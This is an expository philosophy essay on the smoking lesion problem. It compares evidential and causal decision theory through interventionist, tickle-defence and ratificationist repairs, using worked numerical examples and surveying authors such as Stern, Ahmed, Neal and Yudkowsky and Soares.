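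The second term of the mixture conditions on yellowish skin itself, which is evidence of both obsession and iron deficiency. Suppose fatigue lowers Moriah's utility by 10, and its probability is 0.7 among people with yellowish skin and 0.3 among everybody else. If she is 50% confident that she is intervening, the mixture lowers the costume's expected utility by 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 because of fatigue, even though she knows that this correlation is irrelevant to her. The rule treats "not intervening" as one possibility, but an intention can fail to be an intervention in several ways, and each way makes the intention evidence about something different.

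Stern's replacement puts the agent's intention into the causal graph as a variable of its own. The agent spreads her credence over hypotheses about what causes that intention, and then calculates

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [expected utility of intending A if K is true].

Moriah gives some credence to the hypothesis that nothing else in the graph causes her intention, and some to the hypothesis that the obsession causes it. She gives none to the hypothesis that iron deficiency causes it, so fatigue doesn't count in her decision. Ostracism still counts, weighted by her credence that the obsession causes her intention.

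If the lesion is the only common cause, this rule gives the same scores as the simple mixture, so the threshold is again 0.70. Like Stern's earlier formula, the rule doesn't count the agent's act as evidence about the hypotheses. That is why the threshold stays at 0.70 even if 90% of people who intervene smoke, and why the rule isn't EDT.

Schwarz argued that once an agent weighs causal hypotheses in this way, she can condition on ordinary acts and do without interventions. He later retreated a little, reporting in *IDT again* that Stern had persuaded him in conversation that "things are not so easy".

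Stern accepts that under his rule smoking isn't always the right choice in the lesion problem. If the agent thinks that the lesion may be shaping her intention, she has some reason to refrain. To explain why nearly all philosophers disagree, he compares the problem with an example Andy Egan published in 2007. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths as long as she survives, but she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers say that she shouldn't press it. But if pressing is an intervention, it isn't evidence that she is a psychopath, so she should press if she was confident beforehand that she isn't one.

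Stern suggests that people think of their choices as interventions by default. An agent who does so in the smoking case finds that smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion, so nothing prompts her to ask whether she has it. In Egan's case, pressing the button is good only if she isn't a psychopath, so she has to ask whether she is one, and this leads her to consider what pressing would reveal about her. The intuition in favour of smoking might then come from overlooking what smoking would reveal. But a causal decision theorist can reply that she should smoke precisely because smoking is better either way. Stern's explanation shows how the intuition could be mistaken, but not that it is.

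Some interventionists hold that only interventions are genuine choices and that the norms of choice apply to nothing else. If they are right, the agent can reason as if q were 1, whatever its actual value. In his 2019 paper Stern finds this implausible, because an agent who is 70% confident that she is intervening would have to be only 70% confident that she has a decision to make, when plainly she should be deliberating. He sides with the philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued that an agent has something to decide as long as she doesn't know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides.

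In *The Chances of Choices*, by contrast, Stern grants the interventionist this premise and asks whether it is enough. Glymour and Meek's argument has two gaps even if the agent is certain that she is intervening.

### Evidence about the effects of the act

Two independent causes of the same effect can become correlated once we learn about that effect. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates this with Fiona, who eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another. The restaurants have different suppliers, so contaminated food at one is no evidence about the food at the other. The next day she has food poisoning. If she then learns that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner.

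The same thing can happen when one of the causes is the agent's own choice. In Stern's Birthweight Problem, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking in pregnancy can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much worse for the baby. An underweight baby therefore has a better prognosis if the mother smoked. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant, and she must decide whether to start.

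Stern gives no figures, so suppose that 10% of babies have the condition and that the probability of low birthweight is as follows.

| | Baby has the condition | Baby doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mother smokes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mother abstains | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If an experimenter assigns 1,000 expectant mothers to smoke, 90 of the 100 babies with the condition will be underweight, and so will 450 of the other 900. Of these 540 underweight babies, 17% will have the condition. If the experimenter assigns another 1,000 mothers to abstain, 90 babies with the condition and 90 without it will be underweight, so 50% of the underweight babies will have the condition.

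All these women are intervening, by construction, but once the oracle has spoken, smoking still lowers the probability of the condition from 50% to 17%. Low birthweight doesn't affect the comparison, because the baby will be underweight in any case. If the condition has a utility of −100 and the unpleasantness of smoking −1, the conditional expected utility is −17.7 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so an agent who maximizes it will smoke. But nothing she does now can change her baby's genes, so under CDT she should abstain, which is better by 1.

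This doesn't violate the Causal Markov Condition, because the agent has learned about an effect of her intervention. Judea Pearl gives the same explanation for the birthweight paradox, a closely related puzzle in epidemiology.

It matters that the evidence concerns an effect of the *act*. In another of Stern's cases, two genetic conditions each make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, the other disposes them to get lung cancer, and smoking doesn't cause cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short but not why. Abstaining from smoking suggests that he lacks the smoking gene, so his shortness is more likely to come from the cancer gene. Naive EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, although he would dislike it. Conditioning on an intervention removes this reason because his height isn't an effect of his choice, so intervening to smoke or abstain gives him no evidence about either gene.

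Stern calls a choice exotic when the agent has evidence about its outcome. He proposes that the woman in the Birthweight Problem should condition on an intervention that makes the baby underweight, meaning a cause independent of her choice and of the baby's genes, rather than on the low birthweight itself. The probability of the condition is then 10% whether or not she smokes, and she abstains. This is the causal verdict, but to reach it she has to set aside part of the evidence in the oracle's report, namely that her own choice may be why the baby is underweight.

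The usual smoker in the lesion problem has no oracle, so the gap doesn't affect the verdict about her. But it means that conditioning on an intervention isn't a general method for getting causal verdicts from EDT's formula.

### Rational credences that link unconnected things

Schwarz illustrated the other gap with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent who is unsure of the objective chances can treat her intervention as evidence about the lesion even if she is certain that neither influences the other. A defender of Glymour and Meek might reply that such credences are irrational, because an agent who accepts a causal graph with no connection between two variables should treat them as independent.

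Stern answers with a case that involves no choice. Two meteorologists have forecast the weather for 31 July. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans a chance of 0.8 and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8. The optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. You know that one of them has the chances right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. On the day, you see rain in New Orleans. The pessimist is now twice as likely to be right as the optimist, so your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67, even though the rain has no effect on the air in Shanghai.

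The case works just as well if we replace the meteorologists with pundits who disagree in the same way about rain in New Orleans and about whether a European team will win the next World Cup. So it does not depend on a hidden common cause in the world's weather.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, whose 2019 paper Stern discusses, seem to recommend a different response to this kind of uncertainty, in which the agent keeps both forecasts as a set instead of averaging them into a single credence. The two variables are independent under each forecast. In the lesion example with uncertain chances, the agent finds smoking better on both hypotheses, and the spurious correlation never enters her calculation.

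This is a reasonable way to represent someone who has no opinion about which hypothesis is true, but it is less plausible for someone who has one. If you think it equally likely that a coin is fair and that it has two heads, you may surely be 75% confident that it will land heads. Stern reports near consensus, even among philosophers who allow sets of credences, that an agent with definite views about the candidate chances should average them. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu say they haven't yet made up their minds about such an agent. An evidentialist who accepts the proposal must also depart from Jeffrey's theory, which gives the agent a single credence for each event.

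### Equal chances for every option

Stern's remedy lets the agent average over hypotheses, but requires every hypothesis to assign the same probability to her choice. Choosing to smoke then can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another.

The proof takes one line. Let the hypotheses have credences α₁, α₂ and so on, and suppose that each of them makes the choice X independent of the state Y and gives X the chance c. Then

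P(X | Y) = Σ αᵢ · c · Pᵢ(Y) / Σ αᵢ · Pᵢ(Y) = c,

which is also the unconditional probability of X. In the lesion example, keep the two hypotheses on which the lesion has a chance of 0.9 and of 0.1, but let the agent's choice to smoke have a chance of 0.5 on both. The probability of the lesion now stays at 0.5 when she conditions on her choice, where before it rose to 0.82. Smoking scores −26.5 and refraining −35, as under CDT.

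Stern considers two principles that would guarantee this. According to Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of her chance of taking each option. According to Chance Indifference, it is genuine only if every option has the same chance (0.5 each if there are two). The idea behind Chance Indifference is that a choice isn't fully the agent's own if she was already more likely to take one option than another.

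Chance Transparency solves only the problem of uncertain chances. In the Birthweight Problem, the oracle's report raises the chance that the woman will smoke. If the chance was 0.5 before the report, it is 0.75 afterwards on the figures above, since smokers have three times as many underweight babies. She can be certain of that number, so a problem remains even when Chance Transparency is satisfied. Under Chance Indifference, a chance of 0.75 means that she has no genuine choice, and the norms of rational choice don't apply to her.

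If Chance Indifference is right, few of us ever make a genuine choice. Most people arrive at a decision already disposed one way or the other by their genes, upbringing and personality, and someone who can see that smoking is better is presumably more likely to choose it for that reason. Stern admits that the principle may be naive and probably false, and he doesn't endorse it. He claims that someone who wants EDT's formula to deliver causal verdicts needs a constraint of this sort, and that if no such constraint is true, that is an argument against those verdicts.

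The remedy also doesn't solve the original problem. In the population table, smoking and refraining are equally common overall, yet smoking is still strong evidence of the lesion. So equal chances don't make the agent's choice independent of the lesion. Stern gets that independence by also assuming that the agent's choice is an intervention, and the remedy doesn't help the agent know whether it is.

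### Price's free deliberator

The philosopher Huw Price has long argued that this premise comes with deliberation. On his view, developed partly with Peter Menzies, the probabilities that matter in a decision are the agent's own, which Price and Menzies called agent probabilities. She assesses how likely an outcome is on the supposition that she brings about the act freely, with no history that could make it a sign of anything. An onlooker may take her smoking as a symptom of the lesion, but she can't while she is deciding, because from her point of view the act depends on reasons she is still weighing.

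If this is right, the smoker needs no separate estimate of q. Her probability of having the lesion is 0.5 conditional on either act, so EDT recommends smoking.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, bases a more ambitious proposal on a comparison between causation and chance. David Lewis held that knowing the chance of an event normally fixes how confident one should be in it, and that nobody understands chance without understanding this connection. Price wants to make the same kind of claim about causation, that a belief is causal because it constrains the conditional credences on which an agent acts. EDT and CDT would then be the subjective and objective sides of one theory, and they couldn't conflict in the way the literature supposes. In realistic cases, Price sides with causal decision theorists and argues that evidentialists should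 agree with them. He makes an exception for cases with an almost supernatural predictor, where he thinks causation itself is strange.

The main objection is that an agent can have evidence that her act is not free of its past causes. In one hypothetical case, 1,000 earlier agents faced the lesion problem. They knew the statistics, reasoned carefully and regarded their choices as free. Doctors then tested them and found the lesion in 80% of those who chose to smoke and 20% of those who refrained. The next agent has no reason to think that she is different. If she responds to this evidence, her probability of having the lesion given that she smokes is 0.8, so the correlation persists even though she deliberates. If she keeps it at 0.5 because she supposes that her act is free of its past causes, she is no longer using her actual credences, and it is hard to see how her rule differs from CDT.

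Price could treat this as another strange case, in which refraining counts as a means of not having the lesion, and the two theories would then still agree. But the lesion is congenital, and most people would sooner give up Price's account of causation than accept that someone can prevent her own birth defect by choosing not to smoke.

A related defence of EDT, which Stern attributes to Price and Ellery Eells, makes the weaker claim that what the agent knows about her own state of mind will normally screen off her act from the lesion. Stern replies that the agent's evidence about herself isn't always enough, for instance if a predictor responds both to her inclination and to whether she follows through on it. How often it is enough depends on what she can observe in herself.

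### How people treat their own choices

Psychologists have tested whether people think of their choices as interventions, and Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) argue in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that they do. On their account, people decide by imagining an intervention in a simplified causal model, and they know that an event someone deliberately brings about is not a sign of its normal causes.

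*Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments in support of this. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario. In one scenario, a man wondered whether to start doing household chores because men who do them tend to be healthier. Participants were more willing to recommend the chores when the explanation was that chores are exercise than when it was that men who do chores also eat better. Naive EDT would recommend the chores either way, because the correlation is the same.

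An older experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, published in 1984, suggests the opposite. They asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then had the students exercise and told them, falsely, that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. They told half the students that people with the healthier type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half that such people tolerate it for less time. Then the students put an arm in the water again. For 27 of the 38, tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthier heart.

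Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't change what type of heart one has. The students behaved like people who avoid smoking because they don't want to find out that they have the lesion. Yet only nine of them said afterwards that they had tried to change their tolerance, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that they had the healthier heart. This makes some sense, because someone who admits that she kept her arm in the water on purpose knows that her time is no sign of her heart type. She can take it as good news only while she doesn't notice what she is doing.

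The two sets of results are compatible. Hagmayer and Sloman asked people to reason openly about a described decision, while Quattrone and Tversky's students could adjust their behaviour without admitting that they were deciding anything. People may treat an act as an intervention when they know they are choosing it and as a sign when they don't. Naive EDT would describe the first situation poorly and the second fairly well.

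These experiments show how people think and behave, but not what it is rational to do. Most people could be wrong to treat their choices as interventions, and the cold-water students are not examples of good reasoning. The smoker also can't learn from these experiments what her q should be. To work that out, somebody would have to find people who had thought the problem through and chosen to smoke, and check how many of them had the lesion.

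## Conditioning on the desire to smoke

On the tickle defence of EDT, the smoker would not need that investigation, because she can tell for herself whether she wants to smoke. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If she wants to smoke, she therefore has evidence of the lesion before she decides, and choosing to smoke adds no further evidence.

A "tickle" is a feeling that indicates a hidden fact. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) imagines a player of Newcomb's problem whose left little finger tickles exactly when the opaque box is full. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. In the smoking case, the tickle is a craving for cigarettes.

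Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that the agent believes this about herself. (His version conditions on all of her relevant beliefs and desires, a "metatickle", rather than on a single craving.)

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument in formulas for a smoking case. Let T be the desire to smoke, and suppose that among people with the desire, those with and without the lesion are equally likely to smoke, so P(S | T, L) = P(S | T, not L). Then

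P(L | S, T) = P(L | T) × P(S | L, T) / P(S | T) = P(L | T),

because the two probabilities of smoking in the fraction are equal and cancel. The desire screens off the act from the lesion.

### A desire that accounts for the whole correlation

To see how much work the desire can do, suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have it and 10% of people without the lesion do. Of those with the desire, 87.5% smoke, and of those without it, 12.5% do, whether or not they have the lesion. These figures reproduce the original statistics. Among people with the lesion, 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 smoke, and the same sum for people without it gives 0.2. In a population of 8,000, half of whom have the lesion, the numbers are:

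| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 3,500 | 3,150 (90%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| No desire | 500 | 50 (10%) | 3,500 | 350 (10%) |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 3,200 (80%) | 4,000 | 800 (20%) |

The bottom row has the familiar correlation between smoking and the lesion. In each of the other rows it is gone.

An agent who feels the desire belongs in the first row, so she should be 90% confident that she has the lesion whatever she does next. Her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 45.5% if she smokes and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% if she refrains. If cancer has a utility of −100 and the pleasure of smoking +1, smoking has an expected utility of −44.5 and refraining −55, so under EDT she should smoke.

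Someone who notices that she has no desire to smoke should be only 10% confident that she has the lesion. Her probability of cancer is 9.5% if she smokes and 15% if she refrains, and smoking scores −8.5 against −15 for refraining. Even if she wouldn't enjoy smoking, the protection it gives against cancer in this version of the problem is enough reason to smoke.

The agent can assume less under this repair than when she treated her choice as an intervention. She can accept that her craving made her decision perfectly predictable, as long as she knows about the craving. She doesn't strictly need a causal theory either. If the records include who wanted to smoke, she can count lesions among the smokers and non-smokers in the first row and find that the proportions match. Usually nobody has kept such records, and then the causal theory gives her a reason to expect a match.

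### A lesion that does more than create a desire

The result depends on the assumption that the lesion affects smoking only through the desire. Now suppose that it also has an effect of its own. The lesion is still equally common and produces the desire as often as before, but the probability of smoking depends on both:

| Probability of smoking | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | 0.85 | 0.38 |
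| No desire | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Overall, 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it still smoke, so nobody could tell this population from the last one without asking about desires. But smoking is now evidence of the lesion even among people who have the desire:

P(L | S, T) = 0.9 × 0.85 / (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.38) ≈ 0.95

P(L | not S, T) = 0.9 × 0.15 / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.62) ≈ 0.69

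Her probability of cancer is 47.9% if she smokes and 44.3% if she refrains. Smoking scores −46.9 and refraining −44.3, so EDT recommends refraining, even though smoking protects her as much as before.

Oddly, an agent who notices that she has *no* desire to smoke gets the opposite advice. Her probability of cancer is about 13% if she smokes and 14% if she abstains, and smoking scores −12 against −14 for abstaining. So in this population, evidential decision theory recommends smoking only to agents who have no desire to smoke.

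The defence can survive a weaker direct effect. If 85% of people with both the desire and the lesion smoke, EDT still recommends smoking to someone with the desire as long as more than about 49% of people with the desire but not the lesion smoke. But most of this tolerance comes from smoking's protective effect. Suppose instead that smoking gives pleasure worth 1 and doesn't change the risk of cancer, which is 50% with the lesion and 5% without it. Then EDT recommends refraining even when the direct effect is tiny, for example when 88% of people with both the desire and the lesion smoke and 85% of people with only the desire do.

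So in the plain version of the problem, the desire has to account for nearly all of the correlation. Is there any reason to think it would?

### From the lesion to the cigarette

Statements of the problem often don't specify how the lesion leads to smoking. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) formally models a version in which a gene causes both cancer and a *desire* to smoke, and notes that the correlation between the desire and smoking is only implicit. The lesion could work through desires, beliefs, the agent's way of making decisions, or some path that bypasses her decisions.

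EDT can handle beliefs in the same way as desires. A lesion might make people think that cigarettes calm the nerves. If the agent knows that she believes this, she can treat the belief as the tickle and do the same calculation.

Bas van Fraassen once suggested a gene that bypasses deliberation by affecting whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has a reply that Schwarz describes and agrees with in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Ahmed's book. If the gene can interfere after the agent has made up her mind, her choice is between something like *trying* to smoke and not smoking. Smoking may be evidence of the gene, but trying to smoke is not, so EDT recommends trying.

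We can test the reply with the figures that defeated the tickle defence above. Suppose that 38% of people with the desire decide to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and do so. The other 62% decide to refrain. Those without the lesion succeed, but about 76% of those with it smoke anyway. The smoking rates are then 0.85 with the lesion and 0.38 without it, as before. But the *decision* is now no evidence about the lesion, which has a probability of 0.9 either way. Deciding to smoke scores −44.5. Deciding to refrain scores −47.5, which allows for the chance that she will smoke anyway. EDT therefore recommends deciding to smoke, whereas conditioning on smoking itself favoured refraining.

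A critic can answer by moving the lesion's direct effect earlier, to the decision itself. A comment in *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, an online discussion, describes a lesion that causes a preference for smoking and also makes people worse at resisting it and more inclined to rationalize giving in. Susan's choice to smoke would then tell us something even if we already knew all her preferences, and the commenter concludes that she should refrain. Ahmed's reply doesn't help here, because the lesion influences the decision as well as what follows from it. People are seldom good at noticing their own rationalizing, which works best when it goes unnoticed, so an evidentialist can't count on Susan to condition on that too.

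### Could the lesion change how people decide?

The remaining possibility is that the lesion causes smoking by affecting people's decision rule. Perhaps everyone wants to smoke equally, but the lesion makes people more likely to reason like causal decision theorists. The agent then learns nothing about the lesion by introspecting on her desires. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), thinks it absurd to suppose that the lesion works this way.

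Ahmed's argument concerns people who have never heard of the problem. If the case is at all realistic, the lesion makes people smoke whether or not they know that smoking is a sign of it. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to people who don't know this, so a lesion that merely promoted one theory over the other would not affect how much they smoke. The lesion must therefore work in some other way. Ahmed thinks only two possibilities remain, and neither is a problem for EDT. The lesion might affect desires and beliefs, in which case the tickle defence applies, or it might interfere with the act itself, in which case the agent's real option is to try.

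Eells argued for the same conclusion differently. He held that a rational person's decision rule is part of her rationality, and that her training, genetic make-up and so on would overwhelm any influence the common cause had on it. The common cause can change what she believes and wants, but the correct rule is the same whether or not she has a lesion.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts Ahmed's argument for the version Ahmed has in mind, then describes another where it doesn't apply. In this version, everyone in the past wanted to smoke and wrongly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Some people smoked and others abstained. Later research found that a correlation now really existed. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain showed no difference in cancer rates, so smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews showed no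 difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. Nearly the only explanation left is that some common cause affects both how people decide and whether they get cancer.

Everyone in this story knows about the correlation, so there are no uninformed smokers, whom Ahmed uses to rule the explanation out. Neal admits that the story is implausible but doesn't think it much worse than the usual one. He replies to Eells that people can try to be rational and still make mistakes about decision theory. Careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so some of them must be mistaken, whichever side is right.

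In Neal's story everyone wants to smoke, so an agent's desire to smoke is no evidence that she has the lesion, and conditioning on it changes nothing. If smoking is as strongly correlated with the lesion as in the population figures used here, she scores smoking at −40 and refraining at −20. Neal takes EDT to recommend refraining in this case, but he thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than people she considers irrational. Such a person would hardly try to avoid cancer by making decisions she considers bad.

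Neal leaves open whether evidentialists have an argument for smoking in this case. The agent could treat her decision rule as another tickle. If she knows that she follows EDT, she already has whatever evidence that fact provides about the lesion, and her act would add none. EDT would then recommend smoking. But if everyone knew their own rules this well, followers of EDT and CDT would all smoke, and their rules could no longer explain who smokes. So this reply works only if the people in the statistics knew their own rules less well than she knows hers, which is a relevant difference between her and them.

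### Has the defence solved the problem or changed it?

Neal has a more general objection to the tickle defence, which he credits to Ahmed. If an agent can sense whether she has the tickle, he says, she isn't in a real smoking lesion situation, meaning one that could help to decide between EDT and CDT. Once she has noticed her desire, the two theories recommend the same act, so her case can't count against either.

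Ahmed can readily accept this. Critics introduced the smoking lesion as a counterexample to EDT, and it isn't one if EDT gives the right advice. A causal decision theorist would conclude only that the example was badly chosen, and would look for a version in which the agent can't sense the tickle. Neal tries to supply one with a lesion that affects the decision rule.

He also suspects that the defence is too clever. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, but Neal doubts that they reach this conclusion by reflecting that her craving is already evidence about her arteries. They may just see that smoking can't give her the lesion, and the tickle defence may only have been added afterwards to explain their conclusion without causation. This is a fair point about where the intuition comes from, but it counts against EDT only if a theory must also reproduce people's reasons, as Vassend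 thinks it should. An evidentialist could say that people who reason causally get the right answer in this case for a reason they haven't identified.

### Agents who don't know what they want

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the assumptions behind the defence, including that a rational agent is fully aware, or aware enough, of her beliefs, desires and deliberation. Much of the criticism concerns this assumption.

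In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1981) criticized EDT for "managing the news". He granted that a fully rational agent would know her own mind and so wouldn't face a Newcomb problem of this kind. But he thought a theory of rational choice should also be able to advise people who are only partly rational. Someone who can't tell how much she wants a cigarette still has to decide whether to smoke one, and EDT may give her bad advice.

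In the first calculation, where the desire accounts for the whole correlation, EDT recommends smoking only if the agent is more than 95% confident that she has the desire, or about 97% confident that she lacks it. This assumes that the desire influences people equally strongly whether or not they are sure of having it. If her credence that she has the desire is 0.9, choosing to smoke would raise it to 0.98, and refraining would lower it to 0.56. Smoking then scores −43.9 and refraining −37.5, so EDT recommends refraining. Someone with a strong craving can surely reach the required confidence. It is harder for someone with a vague inclination, and harder still for someone like Cheryl, who never notices a craving for bananas.

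One evidentialist reply, which Ahmed takes from Paul Horwich, is that an agent who doesn't know her credences and utilities can't apply a decision rule. Schwarz calls this confused. EDT requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she can do so without knowing what they are, just as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules of grammar. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* likewise insists that uncertainty about one's own credences and utilities really occurs and isn't merely possible, so an agent may understand decision theory perfectly and still be unsure what she ought to do.

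A better reply for the evidentialist is that some agents do have the required knowledge. Fallenstein argues on the Alignment Forum that an AI system would know its own utility function, so it would know whether it valued the equivalent of smoking and would behave correctly after updating on this. That may work for agents that can read their own utility functions, but Lewis's objection was about agents that can't.

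Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983) belongs to the same line of criticism. The difficulty arises when two women have the same craving and the same chance of having the lesion, but one has noticed her craving and the other, who relies on the population figures, has not. Under EDT, the first should smoke and the second should refrain. An evidentialist can reply that the women have different evidence and so should often act differently, just as only one of them need take an umbrella if only she has heard the weather forecast.

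But a forecast could turn out either way, and the result affects what one should do. In the first calculation, the second woman will be better off smoking, according to EDT, whether she discovers that she has the craving or that she lacks it. The defence requires her to know which is true, but EDT gives her a reason not to find out, by the same reasoning that led her to avoid a scan. She expects −20 if she refrains without looking inward and an average of −26.5 if she looks.

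Schwarz reconstructs another of Ahmed's arguments, which doesn't assume full self-knowledge. Suppose EDT recommends refraining. Suppose the agent also knows that smoking is worse news than not smoking, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. Then refraining is evidence only that she responds to bad news, which is a fact about her decision theory and not about her genes. So smoking isn't evidence of the gene, and it can't have been worse news.

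To test this, Schwarz describes a version of the case in which the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes, and does so rationally. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this. She slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to get cancer, but she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire to smoke is.

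If she refrains, she can be sure she lacks the gene, because nobody with the gene refrains. Suppose that half the population has the gene, that 20% of those without it smoke, and that the gene and smoking affect her risk of cancer as the lesion and smoking did before. With her actual utilities, refraining then scores −10 and smoking −41.5, so EDT recommends refraining. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply because the agent doesn't know whether smoking would be worse news for her, since it wouldn't be if she has the gene. Ahmed might say that the case is unrealistic, but as Schwarz says, it only has to be coherent for EDT's bad advice to be a problem, though he isn't fully convinced that it is coherent.

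Ahmed suggests that she could discover her desire by deliberating. As she makes up her mind to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and from this she learns about the desire. Schwarz objects that she gets this information at the wrong time. If she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made her decision, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined because she gives refraining a probability of zero. If she is only fairly confident, then learning that she will definitely smoke would still be bad news.

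As Huttegger explains, Brian Skyrms argued that even if we grant Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions about self-knowledge, deliberation as they understood it doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. The agent's provisional choice changes her beliefs, which changes how good each option looks, which changes her provisional choice, and this process needn't end with her act providing no evidence. In the smoking case, the evidentialist can reply that the craving was there before the agent began to deliberate. If she can feel it, she can condition on it at the start, without waiting for her deliberation to settle. This reply doesn't work for a desire that she can discover only by watching which way she leans.

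### Yudkowsky and Soares on the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the agent can't observe the relevant desire. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and refraining is a sure sign of its absence, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000.

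They use the problem to compare EDT and CDT with their own proposal, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. To apply it, they have to specify how the lesion affects her. They give her one of two utility functions, depending on whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 in one and −$1 in the other. She acts on her utility function without being able to tell which of the two it is.

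Suppose she does in fact love smoking. She imagines first that the decision procedure used by people who love smoking outputs "smoke", and then that it outputs "refrain". Her probability of having the lesion, p, is the same in both cases. Smoking has the higher expected value by p × $1,000, the value of the pleasure multiplied by the probability that this procedure controls her act. So she smokes, as she would under CDT.

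Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused". They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make an agent choose without knowing her own desires. They add that the problem is unfair to EDT in another way, because if the agent lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion in that population. The statistics can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and she can apply them to herself only if she doesn't know that she is different. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, since CDT and functional decision theory handle it well and EDT can use the tickle defence.

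This verdict is generous to the tickle defence, but it doesn't extend to EDT. To show that the theory has a deeper fault, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter. Conditional on paying, she is certain that she has no termites, and conditional on refusing, she is certain that she has them. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. She may know all her desires and still pay, because the termites don't influence what she wants.

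## Conditioning on the decision as it forms

Some agents can't tell how much they want a cigarette until they notice which way they are leaning. They can't condition on that desire when they start to deliberate, but they may learn something about it as they make up their minds. Two repairs of EDT rely on this. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the agent supposes she has already decided and checks whether the chosen act still looks best. In Ellery Eells's version, she keeps track of her inclination while she deliberates and revises her probabilities as it changes.

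### Supposing that one has already decided

Jeffrey replaces EDT's rule with a requirement to make ratifiable decisions. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when one supposes that one has made a final decision to perform it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes Jeffrey's slogan, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Write A* for a final decision to do A. The expected utility of doing B, given that one has decided on A, is

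V(B | A*) = U(O₁) · P(O₁ | B, A*) + U(O₂) · P(O₂ | B, A*) + …

and A is ratifiable if V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*) for every alternative B.

Take the version of the lesion problem in which smoking protects against cancer. Suppose that 80% of people who decide to smoke have the lesion, that 20% of people who decide to refrain have it, and that what people do after deciding is no further evidence about it. The scores are then:

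| | Smoking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision to smoke (lesion 0.8) | −40 | −50 |
| Given a decision to refrain (lesion 0.2) | −13 | −20 |

Naive EDT compares the −40 with the −20, so it compares someone who probably has the lesion with someone who probably doesn't. Jeffrey's test compares the two scores within each row, where the probability of the lesion is the same. Smoking is better in both rows, so smoking is ratifiable and refraining isn't.

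The −50 is the value of refraining after a decision to smoke. If people always do what they decide to do, that combination has probability zero and the figure is undefined. So the test works only if people can fail to do what they decide. Suppose that 1,000 people decide to smoke, 800 of them with the lesion, and that 1% of those with the lesion and 1% of those without it don't smoke because the shop is shut. Of the ten people who don't smoke, eight have the lesion, which matches the 80% used in the table.

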